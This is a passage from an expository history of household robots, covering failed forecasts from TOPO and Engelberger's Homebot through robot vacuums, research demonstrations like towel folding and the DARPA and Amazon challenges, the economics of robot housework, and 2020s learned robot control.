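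The comparison with home computers was also misleading. A computer bought in 1977 could do useful work as soon as a programmer found a use for it, and the first spreadsheet program went on sale two years later. No program could have made TOPO wash a plate, because it had no hands and no way to find the plate. Cheaper chips would improve its voice and its games, but a robot that did housework needed a different body, and its makers would have to solve problems of sight and grip that much better-equipped laboratories had not solved.

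Bushnell thought that usefulness didn't matter much. "Fun sells," he said, and he expected the robot that told the best joke to win. Michael Fowler, an engineer who worked on Gemini, told Ohno that this was a mistake. Visitors scoffed when the staff listed Gemini's abilities, because they wanted a machine that would wash dishes and clothes, clean the house and do the windows. Bushnell's idea had some promise at a lower price, since companies later sold millions of toy robots, but a family that paid thousands of dollars expected the robot to do some work.

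The companies failed quickly. Many of the first TOPOs were broken when they reached the shops. Androbot had projected sales of $25 million for 1984, equivalent to 10,000 units of its planned luxury model, B.O.B., at $2,500 each, but it closed before B.O.B. went on sale. Arctec needed to sell 300 Geminis in the first year to break even. It sold about 60 in total, and its parent company shut it down late in 1986.

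### Engelberger's household servant

Joseph Engelberger, whose company had built the Unimate, took the opposite view to Bushnell. He said that personal robots would not succeed until they did something really useful, and that a robot without an arm was just a computer on a cart. He knew that the arms of the time were limited. To understand a robot's limits in assembly work, he suggested, a person should smear petroleum jelly on a pair of glasses, tie one hand behind their back, put a mitten on the other and pick up some chopsticks. Even so, he published some of the boldest forecast dates of the decade.

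Engelberger began in 1982 with Isaac, a mobile version of the PUMA arm, which he named after Asimov. Afflictor's *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov* (2016) reprints part of Barnaby Feder's *New York Times* article on the plan. Isaac was to serve coffee to Unimation's directors in 1985, and Engelberger also wanted it to heat snacks in a microwave oven and wash dishes. In a 1985 book edited by Minsky, he wrote that existing technology "could be marshaled to create a household servant" before the end of the decade.

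*At Home With Robots*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times article, gives the most detailed version of the forecast. Engelberger's new company, Transitions Research Corporation, was planning a two-armed robot called Homebot that would cook, clean, cut the grass, shovel snow and repair the refrigerator. Engelberger predicted that a rich household would choose between a robot and another Mercedes in 1991, and that by 1997 the choice would be between a robot and a Volkswagen.

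| Made in | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Isaac serves coffee at Unimation | 1985 | Only a prototype |
| 1982 | Companies sell service robots for homes and businesses | 1990s | Yes for businesses; for homes, little besides lawnmowers |
| 1985 | Engineers could build a household servant | Before 1990 | No |
| 1988 | Homebot on sale for about $50,000 | 1991 | No |
| 1988 | Homebot competes with a Volkswagen on price | 1997 | No |

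The 1985 forecast is the easiest to defend, because "could" leaves open whether anybody would pay for the work. Engelberger did persuade six companies, including Maytag, Electrolux and 3M, to fund a study of how to make a robot servant, but three years later there was still no Homebot. In 1982 he had expected domestic robots to reach the market in 1990 at the earliest. In 1988 he still expected them by 1991, although nobody in the meantime had shown a robot that could clean a bathroom.

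His own market research gave him reason to doubt his planned price of $50,000. He asked wealthy people what a built-in, round-the-clock servant would add to the value of a new home. Company presidents said $42,000 on average, manufacturing engineers $39,000 and retired couples $47,000. He might still have found his first few customers among those who would have paid more than the average. To reach the price of a Volkswagen, which was roughly $13,000 for a Golf in 1997, he would have had to cut the cost of a two-armed robot by about three quarters in six years.

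Engelberger wrote in 1985 that builders would have to redesign the home to suit Homebot, as engineers had redesigned factories. By 1988 he expected customers to get a Homebot by buying a new house with a robot "pantry" and other special equipment already installed. This was sensible engineering, but it severely limited the market. American builders completed fewer than 8 million homes from 1991 to 1996, in a country of about 100 million households. Even if every one of those homes had come with a robot, fewer than one household in twelve would have had one by 1997.

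Engelberger did build a hospital robot, HelpMate, a 350-pound box on wheels that carried meal trays. In 1988 he was testing one at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, where the nurses called it Roscoe and gave it a security badge. It navigated the corridors with cameras, infrared sensors and ultrasound, without wires or tracks to follow, and could use the lifts. Dozens of hospitals had HelpMates by the late 1990s, and the medical supplier Cardinal Health bought the business in 1999.

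HelpMate was a real advance on the Stanford Cart, which had needed everything around it to stay still. But it had no arms, so staff had to load and unload its trays, and it worked in hospital corridors, which are wide, level and free of household clutter. By Engelberger's own standard, his successful service robot was a computer on a cart. He had presented it as the prototype for Homebot, but it solved only the navigation part of the problem.

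### How a robot vacuum gets away with mistakes

Electrolux, one of the six sponsors of the Homebot study, began selling the Trilobite, a robot vacuum cleaner, in 2001. It was round, about 35 centimetres across, navigated by ultrasound and returned to its charger when the battery was low. It cost more than $1,500, according to *Home is Where the Robot is*, a 2003 article in The New Atlantis. In 2002 the Massachusetts company iRobot launched the Roomba, which was about the same size and cost $199.

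Rodney Brooks had co-founded iRobot, and the Roomba resembled the insect-like robots he had built at MIT. The early models did not map the home or track their position in it. A Roomba drove until its bumper hit something, then turned and drove in another direction. At times it spiralled outwards or followed a wall. Infrared sensors underneath stopped it at the top of a staircase. Another sensor detected an invisible beam that the owner could place across a doorway.

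Random driving works better than it sounds. Suppose that the robot is equally likely to pass over any part of an open floor, and that it has swept a total area equal to *k* times the floor. Some of this area overlaps, so the share of the floor it has cleaned at least once is about

1 − e^(−*k*).

When *k* is 1, the robot has cleaned 63 percent of the floor, and when *k* is 3, it has cleaned 95 percent. A robot that sweeps 3 square metres a minute would clean 95 percent of a 15-square-metre room in 15 minutes. A careful person could do it in five, but the robot can work unattended. Corners and chair legs reduce the actual coverage, but a patch of dust that the robot misses one day will probably be gone two days later.

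Mistakes matter less in vacuuming than in most other chores. A robot that puts away 50 dishes a day and drops 1 percent of them will break one every two days, and it can't fix a broken dish by trying again. A robot vacuum also doesn't have to recognise dust or work out how to hold it, as a robot picking up a mug would, because its brushes sweep up anything small and loose. Floors are flat in nearly every home because people need them to be. The robot is light and slow enough that a collision seldom does any damage, and its usual failure is getting stuck under a sofa until its owner frees it.

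Even this modest product had taken time. The makers of the RB5X blamed their failure with a vacuum attachment in 1984 on vacuum cleaners rather than on robotics. They had a point, because an ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,000 watts from the mains, far more than a small robot's battery can supply for long. iRobot's engineers added a small suction motor but relied mainly on rotating brushes, because brushes need much less power. Owners also helped by picking up socks and cables before the robot started, which was a very small version of Engelberger's redesigned house and cost nothing.

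### The United Nations forecasts

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published a yearly robot survey with the International Federation of Robotics. In October 2002 it announced that household robots were "on the verge of taking off", a phrase that *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003) repeats. Dawn's *Robots could lighten housework* (2002) explained that UNECE meant computerised vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, not robot servants, and expected their prices to fall as those of personal computers had.

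There were about 21,500 domestic robots worldwide at the end of 2001. The table compares forecasts from five of the surveys with later counts.

| Survey | Period | Forecast sales | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2002–2005 | 700,000 | About 1.9 million |
| 2003 | 2003–2006 | 638,000 | About 950,000 in the first two years |
| 2004 | 2004–2007 | 3.5 to 4 million | About 2.8 million |
| 2005 | 2005–2008 | 4.5 million | About 3.2 million |
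| 2016, floor cleaners only | 2016–2019 | About 30 million | Probably over 30 million |

The New Atlantis reported the 2002 forecast, and Piquepaille's *Robot Sales Are Booming, Especially At Home* (2003) reported the 2003 forecast. Press reports of the 2004 forecast differ. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) mentions more than 4 million additional robots, while CBS News' *U.N. Predicts Boom In Robot Labor* gives a total of 4.1 million in use by the end of 2007, which would mean about 3.5 million more than in 2003. The 2005 forecast is in UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005).

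Most of the outcomes are differences between published totals. *World robotics 2006 executive summary* (2007) reports that companies had sold 1.9 million domestic robots by the end of 2005, and the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2009* (2009) gives a total of 4.4 million by the end of 2008. These totals are probably too low because many manufacturers did not report their sales.

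These errors are what one would expect from extending a short trend. The 2002 and 2003 surveys relied on years when hardly anybody could buy a robot vacuum, and their forecasts were too low. The Roomba then sold so fast that two thirds of the domestic robots in use at the end of 2003 were less than a year old. The next two surveys assumed that something like this growth would continue, and their forecasts were about 25 to 40 percent too high. UNECE was estimating sales of a machine that already existed and worked, and its errors were ordinary for a sales forecast and tiny compared with Gabet's.

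The International Federation of Robotics' 2016 forecast, *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019*, depended on a large increase from the 3.6 million floor cleaners sold in 2015. Sales reached 11.6 million in 2018, according to the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019). If sales in 2016 and 2017 at least matched those in 2015, and sales in 2019 at least matched those in 2018, the four-year total was at least 30.4 million.

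The federation then repeated the mistake of 2004. After sales of personal and domestic robots rose 59 percent in 2018, it projected that they would grow 35 to 40 percent a year, from 16.3 million in 2018 to 61.1 million in 2022. It counted about 20.1 million sold in 2024. The forecast and the 2024 count are based on different samples of suppliers, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

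### Bill Gates and the robot in every home

*A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007), a *Scientific American* cover story by the co-founder of Microsoft, was the best-known forecast of the decade. Gates compared robotics with the computer business of the mid-1970s, as Bushnell's generation had done. He did not say when every home would have a robot, but he quoted other people's figures, including a forecast of 7 million new personal robots by 2008 (excerpted in Econlib, 2006). This was UNECE's projection from 2005, and it included 2.5 million toys and other entertainment robots. The federation's later totals imply that companies sold about 5.1 million, including 1.9 million for entertainment.

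Gates thought that a few home robots might look like the humanoids of science fiction but that more would be mobile devices for specific household tasks. He expected them to become so specialised and common that people would find it hard to say what a robot was. People nevertheless remember his article as a promise of robot servants. Looking back after ten years, Stewart (2017) wrote in *What happened to the domestic robot revolution?* that Gates had expected typical American homes to have robots that cleaned, prepared food, did the laundry and drove the car.

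Gates was therefore right about the kind of machine that would sell, but wrong, or at least very early, about how many kinds would sell widely. By 2017 a household could buy separate robots for its floors, lawn, swimming pool, gutters and cat litter, but only the floor cleaner had become a mass product. Floor cleaners made up 95 percent of the 12.2 million domestic robots sold in 2018, and robots for all other chores made up the remaining 600,000 or so.

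Stewart argues that developers who might have built household robots worked for industry and the armed forces instead, because those customers could calculate what a robot would earn them and offered reliable contracts. This explains some of the delay. iRobot, for example, sold bomb-disposal robots to the US Army. It doesn't explain why Engelberger's sponsors, Honda with its Asimo and the South Korean government all spent money on domestic or humanoid robots without getting a useful servant. Researchers had a robot that could fold towels by 2010, but large orders alone could not have turned it into a product.

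### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication wanted a robot in every home, but sources differ on the date. Gates gave 2013, while *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) and the South China Morning Post's *I, robot* both gave 2020. Oh Sang-rok, who managed the ministry's project, had a personal goal of 2010.

In 2006 the ministry planned a trial in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens. Five types of wheeled robot, costing between $1,000 and $2,000, were to clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors. To keep them cheap, the engineers moved most of the computing to remote computers connected over the internet. The robots therefore didn't need expensive processors, but a wheeled robot without a capable arm still can't pick up a toy or fill a pet's bowl.

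By 2020 robot vacuums were familiar in South Korea, but many homes did not have one, so the ministry missed its literal aim of a robot in every home even if a vacuum counts as a robot. The target was harsh, since few appliances reach every home in a country. The more important failure was that the robot in the trial, which was meant to do several jobs around the house, did not become a common product.

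In Japan, forecasters hoped that an ageing population would create the demand. Gates quoted the Japan Robot Association's prediction that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year worldwide by 2025, ten times its value at the time. The 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024 would have had to cost about $2,500 each to be worth that much. In 2018 the average price, including toys, was about $225. The association must have used a broader definition than the federation, because its starting figure of $5 billion was already higher than the federation's $3.66 billion for 2018, but no reasonable definition would explain the difference between the forecast and actual sales.

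Companies were also working on machines for older people. In 2003 an executive at the toy maker Bandai hoped that by the end of the decade a robot modelled on a cartoon character would help elderly people to change light bulbs. Bandai never sold a robot that could do this. The chore is hard for a machine, which would have to reach the ceiling, grip thin glass and feel when the thread caught. The wider market grew slowly, according to the federation's surveys. In the 2006 edition, the federation called the market for robots that assist disabled people "still small" and expected it to double in four years. Three years later it repeated the sentence. It registered 536 robots for care at home in 2024, which suggests that the market had not doubled many times since.

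Private market researchers did no better than the Japanese association at forecasting the market's value. ecoustics' *Personal Robotic Market Forecast Released* (2007) reported a forecast that year by the American firm ABI Research that personal robots would be worth $15 billion by 2015. Newspapers were still printing the figure in November 2012, as in Swartz's *Robots are marching into homes* (2012). Abdul Rahim quotes a later ABI projection that the industry would grow from $1.6 billion to $6.5 billion by 2017. The federation's figure for 2018 was a little over half of the $6.5 billion projection and less than a quarter of the original $15 billion.

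These revenue forecasts missed by much more than the forecasts of unit sales. A market worth tens of billions of dollars required either general-purpose robots, which might have sold for the price of a car, or vastly more cheap ones. People instead bought floor cleaners for a few hundred dollars each. Because a Roomba and a robot butler would each count as one domestic robot, unit sales could meet the forecasts while the butler remained a prototype.

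Robot vacuums did not develop into more general machines. The 2002 survey had named window cleaners as the next household robot. Later Roombas could map rooms and empty their own dustbins, which made them better at cleaning floors. Installing a program can give a computer a new use, but no program could enable a disc 10 centimetres high, without arms, to do the laundry. The first humanoids that companies offered to households, such as the 1X NEO, did not develop from robot vacuums.

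iRobot did not keep the market it had opened. Chinese competitors sold vacuums that mapped rooms with lasers, often for less money. In August 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, but the two companies gave up the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected, and iRobot dismissed almost a third of its staff. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States, under a plan that would hand ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots. Households were still buying millions of robot vacuums a year, mostly from other companies.

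## Why working demonstrations did not become products

By 2010, laboratory robots had begun to make progress on sight and dexterity, the skills at issue in Moravec's paradox. Over the next few years they folded laundry, opened doors and took groceries off shelves, but households could still buy little except robot floor cleaners. Three demonstrations from this period help explain why such work did not lead to products, because the researchers published what went wrong as well as what worked.

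### Fifty towels

The PR2 was a two-armed robot on wheels made by Willow Garage. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and their students at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed it to fold towels of sizes, colours and materials it had not encountered before. Ness (2010) explained in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* that standard factory techniques could already fold a towel that lay in a known position. The hard part was getting a crumpled towel into such a position. The PR2 lifted a towel from the heap, turned it in front of two high-resolution cameras and searched for corners. Once it held two adjacent corners, it laid the towel on a table, folded and smoothed it, and added it to a stack. It succeeded in all 50 trials.

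The towel-folding robot was extremely slow. The University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) reports that comparing two camera images took two or three seconds, but the robot needed so many viewpoints that it could spend five minutes finding one corner before looking for another. In the comments on Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010), a reader quoted the team's paper as giving an average of 1,478 seconds per towel, or nearly 25 minutes. Torrone pointed out in *Towel folding robot* that the video ran at 50 times real speed. Viewers who missed this would have thought that a towel took half a minute.

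Fifty successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A robot that fails on 6 percent of towels has about a 5 percent chance of folding 50 without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that the PR2 failed less than once in 100 towels, the team would have needed about 300 consecutive successes, which would have taken five days of continuous folding.

Folding later became much faster. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) reported that its two-armed robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems. The robot learned from 4,300 examples where to grip a crumpled garment and whether to fling, drag or fold it, and it succeeded 93 percent of the time. At that rate, it would fail on one or two garments in a load of 20. It also needed an overhead camera, a clear flat table and a garment that stood out from the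 tabletop, so somebody would still have had to bring it the laundry and put the clothes away.

### Eight tasks in an hour

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In the finals, held in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole with a drill, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, the robots carried their own power and the organisers degraded the radio link to imitate a disaster. Of 23 teams, 19 scored points and 10 earned more than half of those available. Only three teams had earned more than half at the earlier, easier trials, where robots had power cables and constant contact with their operators.

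Lewis (2015) lists three teams that completed all eight tasks. The fastest, KAIST from South Korea, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. But the robots had a lot of help from people. On most teams, a remote operator found the valve or door handle in the camera images and marked it for the robot, and The Robot Report counted nine people controlling the robot that came fourth.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) collected the teams' own explanations of their failures. Operators had practised for months, but all of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Small differences from the practice course also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with. Another robot fell after a four-centimetre error in estimating the height of the ground,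 and no two-legged robot that fell got up again.

Atkeson and colleagues competed in the DARPA finals and concluded that there was "something wrong with robotics". Researchers had made many convincing videos, but most robots did badly when somebody else controlled the test. Atkeson and colleagues still expected dramatic improvement if DARPA held more such contests, because its three challenges for driverless cars had preceded real driverless cars. That comparison suggests that a poor first showing doesn't rule out a product, but more than a decade passed between the car contests and a public driverless taxi service.

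### Thirty items an hour

Amazon's contest was closer to a job that a company already paid people to do. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 round in Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a warehouse shelf without human control. The teams knew in advance which 25 products might appear, and the shelves were far less crowded than real ones.

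The winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. It picked about 30 items an hour and missed 16 percent of its targets, whereas a person does a harder version of the job at about 400 an hour with very few errors. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct items, and about half the teams scored nothing.

Some of the failures had little to do with grasping. One promising robot was assigned a shelf layout that made it twist its arm until the vacuum hose wound around it. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the lights in the hall. The organisers had ordered identical products, but some rubber ducks arrived in plastic bags and the crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let the teams choose which version to use, but a robot in a warehouse or a home would have to handle both.

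In 2016 the average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38 percent, even though the bins were more cluttered, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The Delft robot picked 9 of 12 items. Its main rivals placed a board under the shelf so that dropped items would slide into the container, which made the task easier without making the robot more skilful. For the last round, in Nagoya in 2017, Amazon added products that the teams first saw less than an hour before their run. Correll and colleagues had thought that existing or near-future technology could automate this kind of warehouse work, perhaps sooner than many other jobs. A decade after the first contest, Amazon had many more robots but still employed people to pick goods.

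### Thirty steps at 99 percent

Household chores are long sequences of actions like these. Clearing a table might take 30 steps, each of them a grasp, a movement or a placement. If a robot gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the chore, its chance of finishing is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

It would fail at about one table in four. To clear the table successfully 99 percent of the time, it would need a success rate per step of

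0.99^(1/30) ≈ 0.9997,

or about one mistake in 3,000 steps. Even this much better robot would fail about once every ten days if it did ten chores a day.

This calculation underestimates the robot's chances because a robot can sometimes correct a mistake. If it makes an error on 1 percent of steps but detects and corrects nine in ten of them, only one step in 1,000 spoils the chore, and it clears the table 97 percent of the time. Where mistakes do no lasting damage, learning to recover may therefore be easier than learning to be nearly perfect. But the robot has to detect the mistake first, and only a few of the robots in Amazon's 2015 contest had sensors in their grippers that could detect whether they were holding anything.

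The calculation also treats errors as independent, which is usually wrong. A robot that can't see glass tabletops will fail every day, but only in homes that have them. An average success rate of 99 percent could therefore mean that most customers are happy and a few have a useless machine.

One bad failure can make an owner give up a robot that has worked well for months. Kayt Sukel, who wrote the ASME article, had a friend who loved her Roomba for most of a year, until it ran into something the cat had left and ruined a carpet. The friend got rid of the robot at once.

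### What an hour of robot housework costs

A household robot has to compete with hired cleaners, cheaper machines and people doing the work themselves. The table uses assumed prices and lifetimes, chosen to be plausible for the United States in the mid-2020s. The robot costs $20,000, lasts five years and needs $2,000 of repairs a year, so it costs $6,000 a year in total. It attempts ten chores a day that would each take a person a little over four minutes, or five hours a week altogether. A failed chore saves no time and takes the owner five minutes to clear up.

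| Option | Cost per year | Hours saved per year | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher: $800, lasts ten years, saves 30 minutes a day | $80 | 183 | $0.44 |
| Cleaner: $25 an hour, three hours a week | $3,900 | 156 | $25 |
| Robot that finishes 99% of chores | $6,000 | 254 | $24 |
| Robot that finishes 74% of chores | $6,000 | 113 | $53 |

The reliable robot costs about as much per hour as the cleaner, and would cost less in a large family that used it ten hours a week. The unreliable one costs twice as much per hour as the cleaner. Even at a lower price of $5,000, with the same repair bills, it would still cost about $27 an hour. Most households don't employ a cleaner, which suggests that many would not pay this much for a robot either.

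The PR2 was far from these figures. Willow Garage charged $400,000 for it. If one had folded towels day and night for five years without breaking down, each towel would have cost about $3.75. A person paid $25 an hour who folds a towel in 15 seconds costs about 10 cents a towel.

The dishwasher is a more serious competitor to a household robot than the cleaner is. Washing dishes was once among the best reasons to want a robot servant, but a dishwasher does it for less than 50 cents an hour. People still have to load and unload it, which takes perhaps ten minutes a day. A robot bought only for that would cost about $100 for each hour it saved. Washing machines and robot vacuums have also taken over the parts of their chores that are easiest to automate. This leaves a general-purpose robot with scattered, awkward jobs such as sorting socks, and it has to do many of them well to justify its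 price. Sukel doubted that her husband, who is particular about how to load a dishwasher, would let a robot do it, especially one that cost $1,000.

Companies therefore have good reason to build simpler machines. Steve Cousins of Relay Robotics, which makes delivery robots for hotels, told ASME that starting with a general design was a mistake, because it adds complexity long before the robot does any useful work. Henny Admoni of Carnegie Mellon University said that most companies that had recently tried to make robots for household chores no longer existed.

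### Toddlers and repairs

Factories can keep people behind a fence or make them wear safety boots, but hotels and homes can't do this with toddlers. On the first day that Cousins's company had its robot in a hotel, the robot's cameras showed the bare toes of a three-year-old who had come to hug it. Drunk guests later tried to knock it over. That robot had no arm. Adding one would increase the danger, because an arm that can lift a full saucepan can also injure a child. Limiting the arm's speed and force makes it safer, but also makes every chore slower and rules out some of them.

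Research robots could be much more dangerous. Atlas, the humanoid that Atkeson and colleagues used, ran on 480 volts, and they would not touch it without rubber gloves and two emergency stops. It also broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days. They couldn't repair it themselves, so they often ran it with broken parts, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time.

A product would have to be far more durable than Atlas, and even then repairs would be a problem. If a household robot ran four hours a day and broke down once in 2,000 hours, it would need a repair about every 500 days. A factory with 100 robots can employ its own technician, but a company with a million robots in use would face 2,000 repairs a day, scattered across private homes.

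A robot's appearance can make these shortcomings harder to forgive. Arshad Hisham, whose company inGen Dynamics makes a home robot, told ASME that people expect more of robots that look more sophisticated. Owners expect a robot vacuum to bump into chairs, but a robot with a face and two hands seems broken if it can't pick up a sock.

### Twenty years away

Engineers knew about most of these obstacles, but forecasters often set dates as if the obstacles hardly mattered. The best-known study of such dates, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), is about AI in general. It examined 95 predictions of when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and reported that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, with both groups favouring dates 16 to 25 years ahead.

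The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Moravec, Brooks and several others therefore appeared in both groups.

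Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of those by researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54 percent gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The people most committed to the goal were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that career, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

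The clustering of predictions around 20 years ahead doesn't depend on the faulty column. Of all 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) were for dates 16 to 25 years away. One explanation Armstrong and Sotala discuss is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. They called the clustering only weak evidence of a preference for such dates, and it is even weaker evidence about motives, since a person can sincerely expect something in 20 years.

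This explanation doesn't fit the founders of robot companies. Engelberger and the home-robot makers of the 1980s typically promised results within three to six years, soon enough for everyone to see them fail. They had a different incentive, because investors have little use for a product due in 20 years. An engineer who expected to wait that long would also probably not have started the company. So even if every founder was sincere, the public would have heard mainly from the optimists. This is an inference from the dates, since nobody seems to have compared founders' forecasts with those of equally informed outsiders.

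Armstrong and Sotala also point out that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts a robot servant in 20 years may find out only once in a lifetime, whereas people who forecast next year's vacuum sales find out every year.

Forecasters also go wrong when they treat the best trial as normal performance. At Amazon's first contest, the Berlin robot picked ten items, about seven times the average for all teams. Videos are more misleading because builders need to record only one success. A robot that succeeds at a task one time in five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A forecaster who sees the recording may wrongly conclude that only minor improvements remain. If each pick counts as a step, the Berlin robot's error rate would have to fall about 500-fold to reach one mistake in 3,000. That would take nine years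 even if engineers halved the rate every year.

### The forecasts nobody remembers

The famous failed forecasts may be a biased sample, and the bias could be large. If 30 of 100 forecasts were much too early, and people remembered half of those but only 5 percent of the others, about 80 percent of the forecasts they remembered would be failures.

There is good evidence of such a bias in forecasts of human-level AI. Most of the few well-known public predictions from before 1980 gave dates that were too early. But in the early 1970s Donald Michie, whose department built Freddy, surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as had made those predictions. Most of the people he surveyed thought human-level AI was more than 40 years away. Armstrong and Sotala's database apparently counts the whole survey as one prediction. Some robot forecasters were cautious too, including Lighthill and,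 on household robots, Asimov in 1964.

Memory can distort the record of the robots in the same way. A compilation of falls at the DARPA finals had 1.4 million views in its first month, and Atkeson and colleagues complained that it left the public with little idea of what the robots had achieved. Laboratories' videos are biased the other way, toward successes.

The fairest test uses forecasts collected and published before the outcome was known. RAND's 1964 list and the medians from the 1970s survey of production engineers meet this condition. Their forecasts of robot servants and centrally controlled factories were not picked out later because they had failed, and the predicted dates for both were far too early. Two surveys from a period of unusual confidence in technology can't give a reliable rate of failure, but they do show that the optimism was not confined to a few people with something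 to sell. At least half of RAND's automation panel shared it, and most of them were not trying to finance a robot company.

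## Robots that learn from data, 2020 to 2026

The towel-folding robot at Berkeley followed a procedure its programmers had written. In the 2020s many researchers stopped writing such procedures and trained neural networks instead. A neural network is a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect examples or let the robot practise, and a training program changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to what the engineers want. This method worked well for controlling robots' legs before it worked for controlling their arms.

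### Learning to walk in simulation

A small error about the height of the ground had toppled one robot at the DARPA finals. Researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich later made a four-legged robot called ANYmal much harder to trip. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learned to walk by trial and error in a simulator.

The simulator is a program that calculates how the robot's body moves under gravity, friction and the force of its motors. Many times a second, the network receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed the user wants, and outputs a target angle for each joint. The training program adds points for moving at the right speed and subtracts points for falling or wasting energy, then makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. The robot falls in its first attempts, but a simulated fall breaks nothing, and a computer can run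 thousands of copies at once. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal's network on a single graphics chip in less than four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for uneven ground. If 4,096 copies each run for 12 simulated minutes, they produce about 820 hours of experience in total.

A real robot never behaves exactly like the simulated one. Its motors may be weaker or its feet more slippery, so a robot whose network was trained in only one simulated world may fall at once in the real one. The researchers therefore randomly varied the friction, the weight of the body and the strength of the motors, and occasionally shoved the simulated robots. A network that works under all these variations will probably work on the real robot too, so engineers can copy it over without further training.

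In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH reported that the robot ANYmal, controlled by a network trained in simulation, had climbed the Etzel, a Swiss mountain. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with the signposted time of 35 minutes for hikers.

Training in simulation has improved robot hands less than robot legs. A foot mostly presses on firm ground, and if it slips, the next step can correct the mistake. Simulators are much less accurate at modeling how a wet cloth folds or a plug slides into a socket, and somebody has to build a digital model of every object. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20 percent of the time.

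### Copying a human operator

Most robots with arms now learn from people, by imitation learning. An operator steers the arms, often by moving a smaller matching pair, while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the operator's commands. Each moment of the recording is one example. It contains an observation *o*, an instruction *ℓ* such as "fold the shirt", and the movement *a* that the operator made next. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to make the average of

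log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

as high as possible, where π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) is the probability that the network gives to the operator's movement. Nobody has to write down what a shirt is or where its corners are.

In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford built ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation kit that cost about $20,000. Trained on about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, their networks could slot in a battery or open a small plastic cup of sauce 80 to 90 percent of the time. This took people far less time than programming Freddy for a new product had, but each network did only one task, on a familiar table.

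Small errors can build up when a robot imitates demonstrations, a problem that ordinary image recognition does not have. If the gripper ends up five millimetres to one side, the next camera image differs slightly from anything in the demonstrations, so the next movement is likely to be a little worse. Engineers reduce this problem by having the network output a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk. They also record operators correcting the robot's mistakes, so that the training data include recoveries.

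The quality of the demonstrations sets another limit. *GEN-1*, an account of a model by the American robotics company Generalist, attributes the slow and awkward movements in teleoperated data to delays, poor views and the lack of force feedback, without which operators cannot feel what the robot is touching.

### From an image to a movement

A robot foundation model is a single network trained on many tasks and often on many kinds of robot. Most are built on a vision-language model, which has learned from web pages to answer questions about pictures. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 showed that such a model could output movements as if they were words. Its engineers divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps. In unfamiliar situations RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had not learned from the web in this way. Also in 2023,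 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 robots in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. Another shared dataset, DROID, added about 350 hours of demonstrations in 2024.

Physical Intelligence, an American company, has published unusually full accounts of its models. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about 5 billion weights. It produces a movement in five steps:

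1. Up to four cameras take pictures of the room and of the robot's hands. A vision encoder turns each picture into a set of tokens, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process.
2. The instruction and the joint angles also become tokens.
3. A separately trained network of the same design breaks a broad instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", into smaller ones, such as "open the fridge door".
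4. The vision-language part of the model combines all this information. A smaller network attached to it, called the action expert, outputs the next 50 positions for the joints, which cover one second on most of the company's robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these positions, and the model calculates a new chunk from fresh images.

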